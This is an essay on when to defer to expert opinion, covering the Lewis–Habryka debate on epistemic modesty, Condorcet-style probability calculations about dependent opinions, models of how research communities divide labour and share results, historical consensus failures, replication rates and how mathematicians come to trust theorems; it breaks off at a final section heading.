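Lewis, a former doctor, argues that people should defer to experts far more than they do. He thinks a person's own conviction should count for no more than the opinion of one other equally good judge. People should instead adopt an idealised expert consensus, roughly what the relevant experts' opinions would imply after correcting for their biases and differences in ability. His rule of thumb is to find the experts on a question, adopt their view if they converge, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't.

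Lewis's main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of whether a tree is an oak. They have told each other all their reasons, but Adam's credence is still 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, has no reason to favour either of them and should settle on 0.6. Adam and Beatrice know everything Oliver knows about their reliability, so they should too. Lewis adds that if Adam gave his own number extra weight because he has seen the leaves and finds them convincing, he would be counting them twice, since they are already the reason for his 0.8.

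This is persuasive when two people are judging the same evidence. Averaging is not right when their evidence differs, although Lewis says it would still be right if they learned each other's credences without talking. Suppose a tree had an even chance of being an oak before anyone looked, and that Adam saw only the leaves and Beatrice only the bark. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, they should multiply Adam's odds of 4 to 1 by Beatrice's odds of 2 to 3, which gives 8 to 3, or a credence of about 0.73.

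Lewis answers the usual objection to modesty, that experts are often biased or incompetent, by asking whether their critics are any better. If ideology distorts the views of professional economists, it probably distorts those of amateurs too, and the professionals still know more economics. In his example, a student learns in an introductory course that a minimum wage must destroy jobs, then finds that a panel of 38 American economists, who have presumably taken such a course themselves, was about evenly divided on the question.

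Oliver Habryka, who works on designing online discussion platforms, debated this with Lewis at a conference in 2018. In the transcript, they agree about much of the theory, but Habryka expects people who follow it naively to make bad decisions. His best argument is that how experts reach their opinions matters more than how many experts hold them. Someone following the news about whether Iraq had chemical or nuclear weapons would have heard opinions on both sides, but little about how anyone had reached them. If a friend who reasons well then explained why he thought Iraq had none, Habryka says the listener should change his mind considerably. He doubts that the average professor of foreign relations can turn knowledge of the subject into sound probabilities.

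Lewis argues that the listener would give almost no weight to the opinion of a stranger who had spent two hours on Google, and should give his own opinion no more after doing the same search. Lewis also doubts that Habryka's friends reason so much better than people who have studied the Middle East for years, and he would want to see the friends' record of predictions. American intelligence agencies were wrong about Iraq, but that doesn't help anyone tell which expert judgment to reject next.

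Habryka also asks who counts as an expert. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting events, often beat specialists on the specialists' own subjects. Lewis is happy to defer to superforecasters then, because he judges expertise by accuracy, not status. He admits that choosing which experts to trust can be hard. For example, philosophers tend to be atheists, but American philosophers of religion tend to believe in God, and a person could pick whichever group already agreed with him.

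Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, gives a different reason for departing from expert opinion. According to the review *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he thinks society often neglects good ideas even when they are easy to find, so a person can sometimes reasonably believe he has found one the experts missed. Yudkowsky would look at the incentives in each case instead of following a general rule about how far to trust experts. Mistakes in stock prices are hard to find because anyone who spots one can make money from it, but a central banker or a medical researcher may gain nothing by correcting a mistake.

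This justifies a particular departure from expert opinion only if the person can tell which fields have gone wrong. Lewis notes that most crackpots have a story about why the mainstream ignores them. He proposes that people with a new argument should show it to the experts and, until then, believe what they expect the experts would believe after seeing it. This is good advice where experts respond to good arguments, but Yudkowsky complains that in some fields they have little reason to.

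Modesty may also undermine itself. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a shorter version of Lewis's essay, asks what a modest person should do if the experts on epistemology reject strong modesty. Someone who followed Lewis's rule consistently could be no more confident in it than epistemologists are, though their rejection wouldn't show that modesty is mistaken.

Symmetry does seem to settle what equally good judges of the same evidence should do. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often a dissenter is a better judge than the experts. Lewis has the stronger case on that question, because few dissenters have a record showing that they are better judges.

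Habryka's worry about many people deferring at once is harder to answer. A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* extends the oak example. Beatrice moves to 0.6, as Lewis advises, but Adam stays at 0.8. Charlie, whose own view is 0.4, then averages the three numbers and gets 0.6, whereas the average of the three original opinions is 0.53. He has counted Adam twice, because half of Beatrice's new number came from Adam. They could avoid this by reporting their own impressions separately from their final beliefs. Lewis accepts something similar for researchers, who can argue for their own theories while admitting that they would bet on the consensus if forced to choose.

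### How much agreement is worth

The best-known argument for trusting numbers is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose n people, where n is odd, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each has the same probability p of being right, and their votes are independent once the correct answer is fixed. The probability that the majority is right is then

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

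where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k people out of n. If p is greater than one half, this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. When each person is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right 84 per cent of the time and a majority of 25 is right 98 per cent of the time. If p is less than one half, larger groups do worse, and the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong.

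Votes are independent here if, once we know the right answer, learning how one judge voted gives us no further information about how another voted. Good judges can meet this condition and still agree often, simply because they are good. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, gives the example of two students who each answer logic problems correctly five times in six. Even if neither copies the other or shares the other's blind spots, they will agree on about 72 per cent of the problems.

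Condorcet's theorem says how often majorities will be right before anyone has voted. A non-expert usually knows how the experts have voted and wants to know whether they are right. Suppose five independent experts, each 70 per cent reliable, all say yes, and that yes and no were equally likely to begin with. They would all say yes with probability 0.7⁵ if yes is correct and 0.3⁵ if it isn't, so

P(yes | all five say yes) = 0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.16807 / 0.17050 ≈ 0.986

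Five moderately reliable people can therefore justify 98.6 per cent confidence in a claim. But if the claim had only a 1 per cent chance of being true before anyone spoke, the same five opinions would raise that chance to about 41 per cent.

On these assumptions, only the margin matters when experts disagree. A vote of three to two carries the same weight as one expert's opinion, and a vote of 53 to 47 gives the majority's answer a probability of 99.4 per cent. The second figure is not credible, because a hundred independent experts who were each right 70 per cent of the time would split about 70 to 30. A vote of 53 to 47 is strong evidence that the experts are less reliable than that or are not independent.

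Doubts about independence matter even more when everybody agrees. Suppose ten experts, each 70 per cent reliable, all say yes. If they were certainly independent, the probability of yes would be 99.98 per cent. But suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that all ten are merely repeating one source, who is also 70 per cent reliable. In that case they are bound to agree, and they are right whenever the source is. The probability of ten yeses is then

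- If yes is correct: 0.8 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.7 ≈ 0.0226 + 0.1400 = 0.1626
- If no is correct: 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.000005 + 0.0600 = 0.0600

P(yes | all ten say yes) = 0.1626 / (0.1626 + 0.0600) ≈ 0.73

So ten agreeing experts are barely stronger evidence than one. Ten independent experts of this quality would seldom be unanimous, whereas ten people repeating one source always would be, so unanimity raises the probability that they are repeating a source from 20 per cent to about 90. Even if that probability had started at only 1 per cent, the ten opinions would justify only 92 per cent confidence in the claim.

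Some dissent would strengthen the case for yes. If eight of the ten said yes and two said no, they could not all be repeating one source, and the probability of yes would be 99.4 per cent. Real experts can copy in smaller groups, so the contrast between unanimity and partial agreement is sharper in this model than in reality. But a non-expert who hears that a field is unanimous should still ask whether its members could easily have disagreed.

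### When a second opinion adds something

Goldman argued that an opinion adds nothing if it is not independent of one that the listener has already counted. He was thinking of people like a guru's devotee, who would believe whatever the guru said. To see why the devotee adds nothing, consider how much more likely his agreement would be if the claim were true:

P(second agrees | first says yes, and yes is correct) / P(second agrees | first says yes, and yes is wrong)

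After taking the first opinion into account, the listener should multiply his odds by this ratio. The devotee agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle is true in general. He argues that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and gives a qualified defence of "going by the numbers", or siding with the larger group of experts. But he concedes that the economics of information cascades points to some truth in the principle.

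An information cascade can arise when people decide one after another and can see earlier choices. Suppose each person has private evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time, and follows it when the evidence for yes and no is balanced. If the first two say yes, the third should say yes even if her own evidence points to no, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. A thousand people may end up agreeing, but only the first two have revealed their evidence, which makes yes about 84 per cent likely.

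Still, a follower can add evidence if he was careful about whom to follow. Barnett discusses a case from Lackey in which a student, Chad, copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. Suppose an onlooker thinks Beth is equally likely to be a good student, who is right 90 per cent of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. When he sees her answer, he should think it 70 per cent likely to be correct. Chad knows which she is, and will copy her if she is good and otherwise leave the answer blank. If the onlooker sees that Chad has copied her, he should raise his credence to 90 per cent, although Chad has not read the problem.

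Lackey concludes from such cases that dependent opinions tend to add some evidence of their own. Barnett thinks this goes too far, and proposes that an opinion adds nothing if the listener could have predicted it with certainty from an opinion he had already heard. The onlooker couldn't be sure in advance that Chad would copy Beth, so he learned something when Chad did. If he had already known that Chad had checked Beth's record and approved of it, he would have learned nothing new from the copying.

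Barnett's proposal also covers people who have never influenced one another. He imagines that Dawn judges the sex of a chicken from its head movements, while millions of other people judge it from the chicken's strut. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says a passing chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. Anyone who knew the answer one of the millions got from the strut could predict the answers of all the rest, so the millions count as one person, and an observer should think the two answers equally likely.

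Being hard to predict isn't enough to make an opinion valuable. Barnett imagines that Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer on any number from one to five, and writes the opposite on a six. Nobody can be sure what he will write, but someone who already knows Beth's answer can learn from his only whether he rolled a six. The ratio above gives the right result here too. It is 1, because Chad is as likely to agree with Beth when she is wrong as when she is right. Goldman's principle is correct if calling an opinion non-independent means that this ratio is 1, but false if it means only that one person got the opinion from another.

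A follower's agreement is still evidence if he might have caught a mistake. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad copies her answer after checking it. He never changes a correct answer, and he has a 50 per cent chance of catching and correcting a mistake. He is therefore twice as likely to agree with her when she is right as when she is wrong. His agreement doubles the odds that she is right from 5:1 to 10:1, which raises the probability from 83 to 91 per cent. Agreement from an independent student as good as Beth would have raised it to 96 per cent. If Chad had caught only one mistake in ten, his agreement would have raised it to just 85 per cent.

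If a co-author would have objected to a bad analysis, the fact that he didn't object is some evidence that the analysis is good. Hardwig's physicists relied on one another in something like this way when they argued over their draft. Barnett applies the same test to a person convinced by an argument, asking whether a bad argument would have convinced him too. Agreement from the unsure people whom AI systems persuaded as easily of false claims as of true ones would be almost no evidence that a claim is true.

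Agreement between two people can even be stronger evidence than it would be if their opinions were independent. If Beth and Chad are good at different kinds of problem, they may almost never make the same mistake, so an answer they agree on is very likely to be correct. Barnett describes an extreme case in which each is right five times in six but they are never wrong on the same problem, so any answer they agree on must be correct.

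Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, challenges Dellsén's proof that agreement is more reliable among experts who decide more independently. The proof assumes that more and less independent groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. Since the less independent group agrees more often overall, all of its extra agreement must then be on false claims. Wright shows that the result reverses if we instead assume that both groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is false.

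Suppose two experts each accept 70 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, and that true and false claims are equally common. If the experts are independent, they both accept 49 per cent of the true claims and 9 per cent of the false ones, so a claim they both accept is 84 per cent likely to be true. If they influence each other, this figure can rise or fall. It rises to 87 per cent if they both accept 60 per cent of the true claims and still 9 per cent of the false ones, and falls to 71 per cent if they both accept 49 per cent of the true claims but 20 per cent of the false ones. Experts who show each other good evidence may be more like the pair at 87 per cent, while those who have learned the same mistakes from the same few papers, as can easily happen in a small field, are more like the pair at 71 per cent.

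## When a research community's agreement tracks the truth

Experts who influence one another may agree because they have shared good evidence or because they have spread a mistake. Which is more likely depends partly on how their community divides its work and passes on its results.

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) begins with the phlogiston theory, which held that burning objects release a substance called phlogiston. Almost every chemist in Europe favoured it in 1774, but by 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen-based chemistry had replaced it. Kitcher imagines that the evidence supported phlogiston by 51 per cent to 49 until noon on 23 April 1787, when one of Lavoisier's experiments reversed the figures. If all chemists had followed the evidence, they would all have backed phlogiston that morning and oxygen soon afterwards. Each of them would have been reasonable, but the community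 would have committed itself entirely to a theory barely more likely than its rival.

### Dividing researchers between rival approaches

Suppose ten researchers are trying to solve a problem. Approach A is right with probability 0.6 and approach B with probability 0.3, and they can't both be right. If an approach is right, n people working on it will find the result with probability 1 − 0.5^n. One person therefore has an even chance, and each extra person halves the remaining chance of failure. The probability that somebody solves the problem is

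P(success) = 0.6 × (1 − 0.5^n) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5^(10 − n))

where n is the number of people working on A.

- Ten on A, none on B: 0.599 + 0 ≈ 60 per cent
- Seven on A, three on B: 0.595 + 0.263 ≈ 86 per cent
- Five on each: 0.581 + 0.291 ≈ 87 per cent

The last three people on A add almost nothing there, but they would add 26 percentage points by moving to B. For N researchers and a success curve of this shape, Kitcher's formula for the best number on A is

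n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that A and B are right, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Here k is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the formula gives 5.5. Five and six are equally good.

Researchers who each chose the approach most likely to be right would all choose A. Kitcher points out that researchers who only wanted a prize might do better. Suppose everyone working on the successful approach has an equal chance of winning the prize. With seven people on A and three on B, each person on A has an 8.5 per cent chance of winning and each person on B has an 8.8 per cent chance. Switching would lower anyone's chance, to 7.0 per cent for a move from A to B and 7.5 per cent for a move from B to A. So nobody would switch, and the community would have an 86 per cent chance of success.

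Ambition doesn't help when an approach produces little until enough people are working on it, because nobody wants to go first. Suppose there are 100 researchers, and an approach needs 30 of them to reach its full potential. If everyone works on approach A, each has a 0.6 per cent chance of winning the prize. On one of Kitcher's curves, a researcher who moved alone to approach B would have only a 0.1 per cent chance. But if the head of a laboratory took ten people to B, each would have a chance of almost 0.8 per cent, and others would gain by following. They would stop moving when about a third of the community was on B, and the chance that somebody would succeed would have risen from 60 to 90 per cent.

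Kitcher gets a similar result for rival theories. Dividing the community is better than putting everyone on the likelier theory if

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the two theories, and p is the chance that a true theory will overcome its present difficulties if enough people work on it. The value of everyone having worked on the true theory from the start is u₁, and the value of settling the dispute after dividing the work is u₂. On that morning in 1787, q₁ − q₂ was only 0.02. Even if u₂ were half of u₁, chemists should have divided their efforts as long as p was greater than 4 per cent.

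The number of people working on an approach therefore does not measure how likely researchers think it is to be right. In the first example, the community does best with five people on each approach, although A is twice as likely to be right. In the second, all 100 researchers may stay on A even if every one of them thinks B has a 30 per cent chance. Someone who wants to know what researchers believe has to ask them. If Sanders learned that few computer scientists work on keeping advanced AI under control, he could not infer that the others think the danger is small.

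### How much researchers should share

When researchers divide their work, sharing every result with everyone can do harm. Zollman gives an example in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. Four medical researchers are comparing a new treatment with an old one. They already understand the old treatment, so only tests of the new one can show which is better. The probabilities they give to the new treatment being better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment she prefers, so only the last two test the new one.

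The new treatment is in fact better, but both tests give a discouraging result. A test does this 40 per cent of the time if the treatment is better and 60 per cent of the time if it is worse, so the chance of two such results here is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. After all four researchers have heard both results, their probabilities that the new treatment is better fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody tests it again, so nobody finds out that it is better. If the most optimistic researcher had heard only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56, and she would have run another test.

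Zollman simulated small groups of researchers in this position, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. When each researcher saw only the results of two neighbours on a circle, the group settled on the better treatment more often than when everyone saw all the results, but it took longer. In groups of six, when only one person was still testing the new treatment, a fully connected group was almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round as the most reliable network. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), Zollman found that giving researchers extreme opinions at the start also keeps a community from settling too early. A community with both extreme opinions and limited communication may never settle.

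The researchers in these simulations faced a very hard problem, since the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports results for easier problems. In groups of ten whose members each treated 1,000 patients a round, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. The circle also made little difference to accuracy in larger groups, even on the original problem. With 100 researchers, the fully connected group found the better treatment in 99.12 per cent of runs, and the circle found it in all of them. But the circle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

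So sharing less helps only when there are few researchers, little new data in each round and almost no difference between the options. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that researchers most need one another's data under these conditions. They would rather some researchers kept testing the less promising option, or the community demanded more data before settling on one. This fits Huang's finding that scientists did much better if they waited before consulting colleagues. An outsider might therefore ask how long a community kept investigating alternatives before agreeing, which is easier to find out than who was talking to whom.

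What researchers share also matters. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulate chemists who each assign a probability to both the phlogiston theory and the oxygen theory. In the simulated world, solids gain weight when they burn, as the oxygen theory predicts. Eight chemists observe how much gas the burning takes up, which both theories initially predict equally well, and eight observe the change in weight. When the two groups tell each other only what they expect under each theory, the gas observers come to favour phlogiston and the weight observers oxygen. Both groups settle on oxygen when they also share how strongly they favour each theory.

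Passing on opinions helped here because one group had the decisive evidence, but it did harm in Huang's simulations because scientists listened to colleagues whose reputations were partly due to luck.

### Believing researchers in other fields

Scientists are not experts on most of what other scientists have discovered. *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities* (Mayo-Wilson, 2013) models researchers who each study one of several drugs. Those who study the same drug share their data, but those who study different drugs can only ask each other whether a drug works. Mayo-Wilson assumes that specialists eventually find the truth about their own drug, and compares six rules that non-specialists might use to decide whom to believe.

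Four of the rules eventually spread the truth to everyone, as long as some chain of contacts links every researcher to every other:

- Believe any contact, chosen at random.
- Believe a randomly chosen specialist if one is among your contacts, and otherwise any contact.
- Believe whichever contact has the shortest chain to a specialist.
- Believe the majority of the contacts with the shortest chain.

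Even the first rule works, because a specialist's opinion always has some chance of spreading from person to person through the whole network, after which nobody hears any other opinion.

The two rules that can fail are following the majority of all one's contacts, and following the majority of one's specialist contacts, or of all one's contacts if none are specialists. Suppose three researchers who know no specialist in some drug talk mostly to one another, and all start out thinking the drug is useless. Each will find that most of her contacts agree with her, so under either rule the three may keep believing this forever, whatever the specialists discover.

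In Mayo-Wilson's simulations, the four successful rules were about equally fast on hard questions, because discovering the answer took much longer than spreading it. The rules differed when researchers sometimes misunderstood or misled one another, and none of them guaranteed that everyone would end up permanently right under those conditions. Researchers who believed a random contact made the most mistakes, followed by those who looked for a specialist and those who looked for the shortest chain. Researchers who followed the majority of their closest contacts made the fewest.

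Counting how many people agree is therefore useful once someone has identified those closest to the evidence, but can mislead before that. A petition signed by thousands of scientists may be weaker evidence on a question than the views of the few dozen who study it. But the specialists in Mayo-Wilson's model always reach the truth eventually, and an outsider can't assume that real specialists will.

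### Proposed tests of a consensus

The philosopher Boaz Miller proposes three conditions under which shared knowledge is the best explanation of agreement among experts. They must share standards, so that they mean the same thing by the claim and count the same things as evidence for it. Several lines of evidence must appear to converge on the claim. The experts must also be socially diverse, which makes it less likely that they agree because of a common interest or prejudice.

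The first condition is easy to overlook. Hallgren and colleagues note that, in the combustion simulations, people who favour different theories can still make similar predictions. Two groups of scientists who expect the same measurements may therefore have no agreed explanation for an outsider to accept.

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, puts more emphasis on criticism. She argues that a claim earns trust by surviving the objections of a community that has ways of raising them, such as peer review and conferences. She doesn't think that a single scientific method makes science trustworthy, or that individual scientists are especially objective. Diversity matters to her because people with similar backgrounds may share an assumption that none of them notices.

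Peter Vickers, another philosopher, thinks we can expect a claim to last if at least 95 per cent of the relevant scientists regard it as established, and if their community is large, diverse and international. An outsider could check this with a survey, without having to judge the evidence. But someone must still decide which scientists are relevant, and that choice can change the result a great deal, as it does when philosophers are surveyed about belief in God.

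Dellsén adds that some dissent can strengthen the case for the majority view, because it suggests that community members think independently. This is why, in the earlier calculation, agreement among eight of ten experts could be better evidence than agreement among all ten. It is also compatible with Vickers's threshold, which allows up to 5 per cent to dissent. But dissent is a sign of independence only if the dissenters would have joined the majority had they found its evidence convincing. An industry's paid spokesman would have dissented anyway, so his dissent doesn't show that the others think independently.

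### Two failures and two successes

In the 1920s and 1930s, most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move. They had apparently rigorous demonstrations that the necessary forces would be impossibly large. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory, and discoveries on the sea floor vindicated them in the 1960s. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because du Toit persisted, even if it was unreasonable of him.

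The agreement against Wegener does poorly on Miller's second condition because it relied heavily on one argument, that nobody knew of a force strong enough to move a continent, while similar fossils and rocks on opposite sides of the Atlantic supported him. It was also less international than it may have looked from America, where geologists were especially hostile to his theory. Oreskes has written a history of the episode.

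The other failure concerns stomach ulcers, which doctors in the mid-twentieth century treated mainly by reducing acid. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered that the major cause is a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, and they later won a Nobel Prize for it. According to the usual story, researchers had given up on bacteria because of a 1954 study by Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, who examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. His method was unsuitable for detecting *H. pylori*. Zollman used the case to illustrate how one misleading result can spread too widely.

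Contrary to the usual story, Palmer's study probably didn't end research into bacteria as a cause of ulcers, because that research had almost stopped already. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the 11 years before the study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and other researchers could not repeat their results. Cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion seemed to cure patients. Stress also became a popular explanation, especially after ulcers spread among troops in the Second World War.

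The proposed tests would have worked less well for ulcers than for continental drift. Laboratory work on acid, the results of surgery and the wartime cases could easily have looked like converging evidence. Surgery even had the kind of visible success that ordinarily gives outsiders a reason to trust a profession, but that success showed only that reducing acid helped, not that acid was the underlying cause.

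It is also unclear whether 95 per cent of gastroenterologists would have said that bacteria don't cause ulcers. Most of the papers never discussed the idea, and researchers who have not considered a hypothesis have not rejected it. Oreskes's emphasis on criticism is more helpful here. Freedberg and Barron had already found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned about the staining method that Palmer later used. Palmer cited their paper, but hardly anyone followed it up.

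Other consensuses have withstood eminent critics. Joseph Priestley, who had isolated oxygen, was still defending phlogiston in the 1790s with a handful of allies. In the late 1950s Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, objected to the growing agreement that smoking causes lung cancer. He suggested that some people might inherit tendencies both to smoke and to develop the disease. But the risk rose with the number of cigarettes people smoked and fell after they quit, which is hard to explain by inheritance.

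An outsider who judged by eminence would have done badly in these cases, since Priestley and Fisher were at least as distinguished as du Toit. Judging by the variety of the majority's evidence would have worked better, although that is easier to see in hindsight. Four famous cases also can't show how often a consensus fails.

Radomski and colleagues think that scientists rarely abandon a better theory altogether. Their most prominent examples are Mendel's genetics, continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers. The list omits mathematics, where communities have accepted faulty proofs. More often, they say, a community that is rejecting a good theory too early stays divided, which leads to controversy. This is encouraging, but we know only about the mistakes that somebody later corrected.

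Vickers can also set aside some older failures. Almost every European chemist once accepted phlogiston, but they were a small group on one continent. Excluding such cases is reasonable, since a small group is more likely to share a mistake. But it leaves less history to test his rule against, because large international scientific communities are fairly recent.

### Replication and the reliability of single findings

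People who doubt scientific consensus often point out that many published results fail when other researchers repeat the work. The newest large test comes from the SCORE programme, which involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The programme's replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), covers 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The researchers used the original materials where they could and had their plans reviewed in advance. A typical replication was large enough to have a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported.

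The replication team obtained a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 of the 274 claims, or 55 per cent. Counted by paper, the success rate was 49 per cent, and rates ranged from 42.5 to 63.1 per cent across disciplines. Tim Parker, a biologist who was not involved, told The New York Times (2026) that the low rate was consistent with earlier, smaller studies.

A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false. The team chose only positive results, and it expected some effects to shrink on a second attempt because they would have been partly due to luck. The replication rate also depends on how success is measured. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent across thirteen measures.

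Even so, accepting a finding in these fields because one paper reported it is a considerable risk. The paper's reviewers thought it worth printing, but the rest of the field may never have read it, let alone agreed with it. A consensus, by contrast, usually forms after many studies, and claims that fail repeatedly tend to drop out along the way.

A field in which half of all new findings are false could still have a very reliable consensus if it waited for two successful, independent replications before agreeing. Suppose a replication succeeds 95 per cent of the time if a claim is true and 5 per cent of the time if it is false. After one success, a new claim in this field is 95 per cent likely to be true, and after two independent successes it is 99.7 per cent likely.

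Repetition protects much less against a flaw that all the studies share, just as ten experts who rely on one source are barely better evidence than one. Repeating Palmer's study with the same stain would have missed the same bacteria, so somebody had to use a different method to find them.

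## Accepting a theorem without evaluating its proof

In practice, mathematicians take a great many theorems on trust, even though they should be the experts best able to do without one another's word. A proof is an argument from agreed starting points to a conclusion, and all of it is supposed to be on the page. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) notes that a reader can in principle replicate a mathematical paper just by reading it. According to *How mathematicians obtain conviction* (Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos), the received view is that mathematicians get their certainty from deduction and not from authority.

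Endorsing a theorem means accepting that it is true, for whatever reason. Evaluating a proof means following it and judging for oneself that each step holds. A student who believes the Pythagorean theorem because it is in a textbook has endorsed the theorem without evaluating a proof. Mathematicians may cite a theorem that they have only endorsed. *What is a Theorem?* (Jackson, 2018) proposes that people may cite a statement as a theorem if and only if mathematicians as a community accept that it has a proof. Someone who cites it therefore has to know what the community accepts, which is easier than reading the proof.

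### What a citation relies on

The geometer William Thurston learned this custom as a graduate student at Berkeley. He recalls in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that he noticed which facts other papers quoted without proof, picked up some idea of why they were true, and then felt free to quote them himself, not necessarily having read the papers he cited. The practice made him suspicious at first, but when he asked about a result, people could explain it or send him to someone who could. He also discovered that some published theorems were generally known in the field to be false, though an outsider reading the journals would not have known which ones.

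Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, asks which of six theorems a mathematician would bet on. The bettor loses $10,000 if somebody convincingly shows within a year that the theorem is false, and otherwise wins $10,000. The candidates are:

- a result of the bettor's own, just submitted to a journal
- a result from a brilliant young mathematician's thesis, recently published in a reputable journal
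- an insignificant result in graph theory with a complicated proof, from an obscure conference in 1970
- the classification of the finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages in about 500 papers
- the Pythagorean theorem
- the Riemann mapping theorem, from a branch of mathematics that is not the bettor's own

Pelc would bet only on the last two. He has never seen a proof of the Riemann mapping theorem, but it is old and important, and many people have checked and used it. He has checked every line of his own new proof but wouldn't bet on it, because referees often find mistakes in such proofs. The thesis has satisfied its referees, but other mathematicians have not had time to use the result. The graph theory result may never have had a careful reader besides its author.

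The bet is a crude measure of belief. At even odds, anyone who thinks a theorem is more likely true than false can expect to gain by betting on it, and the bettor also wins if the theorem is false but nobody finds out that year. Pelc's refusals probably reflect a strong aversion to losing $10,000. But he is surely right that endorsing an old theorem can be safer than trusting one's own evaluation of a new proof.

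Mathematicians will also believe a proof after seeing only part of it if it fits their picture of the subject and the remaining details look standard, according to Granville (2023) in *Proof in the Time of Machines*. They expect any mistakes in those details to be easy to fix, and they are often right. Nathanson (2008), in *Desperately Seeking Mathematical Truth*, says that when Daniel Gorenstein reread the papers on finite simple groups to write an account of the classification, he found mistakes but could always patch them.

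Hardwig's own mathematical example of this kind of dependence, in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), is Louis de Branges's proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, which limits the size of the coefficients in certain power series. Ludwig Bieberbach had proved it for the second coefficient in 1916, and others had since proved it for the third through the sixth. De Branges proved it for all of them in 1984, but he needed help. Purdue University's *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem* reported that Walter Gautschi, a computer scientist there, helped him test it numerically. Richard Askey and George Gasper had already published an inequality that the proof required.

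De Branges had announced wrong proofs of other results before, and few American specialists wanted to read his very long manuscript. A seminar in Leningrad went through the argument with him between April and June 1984 and confirmed it. In *A proof of the Bieberbach conjecture*, de Branges thanks the seminar's members and says that E. G. Emel'ianov, the first to confirm the proof, found a version that required no knowledge of the theory behind it. For an outsider, the seminar's verdict was much better evidence than de Branges's track record, because a group that spent weeks on a wrong proof and could rework it in its own terms would probably have found the mistake.

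### What evaluating a proof adds

Someone who evaluates a proof learns which assumptions it uses, how far the result extends and what would break it. Take the rule that a whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. The digits of 471 add up to 12, which is divisible by 3, so 471 is too. The proof only requires rewriting the number:

471 = 4 × (99 + 1) + 7 × (9 + 1) + 1 = (4 × 99 + 7 × 9) + (4 + 7 + 1)

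The first bracket is a multiple of 3, so 471 is divisible by 3 exactly when the second bracket is. The same argument works for any number, because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are each one more than a multiple of 3.

Suppose a programmer learns from a reliable source that a number is divisible by 3 if the sum of its digits is, but she never sees the proof. She applies the rule to "12" in a computer system that writes numbers in base eight, where "12" means one eight and two ones, or ten. The digits add up to 3, so she wrongly concludes that ten is divisible by 3. The rule is true, but it assumes that the number is written in base ten, and nobody told her that.

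A colleague who had followed the proof would see that it relies on 10 being one more than a multiple of 3. He could tell that the rule also works for 9, for the same reason, and that it fails in base eight because 8 is not one more than a multiple of 3. He could also work out that, in base eight, adding the digits tests for divisibility by 7.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem is easy to misapply in a similar way. According to *Passages of Proof*, by Calude, Calude and Marcus, a formal system cannot prove every true statement of arithmetic if an algorithm can list its axioms and rules, it includes arithmetic, and it is free of contradictions. A person who remembers only that "formal systems are incomplete" would expect Euclidean geometry to be incomplete, but Alfred Tarski proved that it is complete. The theorem doesn't apply because Euclidean geometry deals with points, lines and circles and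 has no terms for the individual whole numbers.

A reader can avoid this mistake without reading Gödel's proof, because a full statement of the theorem includes its conditions. The programmer's mistake is harder to avoid because the usual statement of the rule omits its assumption. People who cite theorems in arguments about AI can make either mistake. Expert endorsement is enough for someone who uses a theorem exactly as stated, in the kind of case its authors had in mind.

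### Proofs that convince strangers

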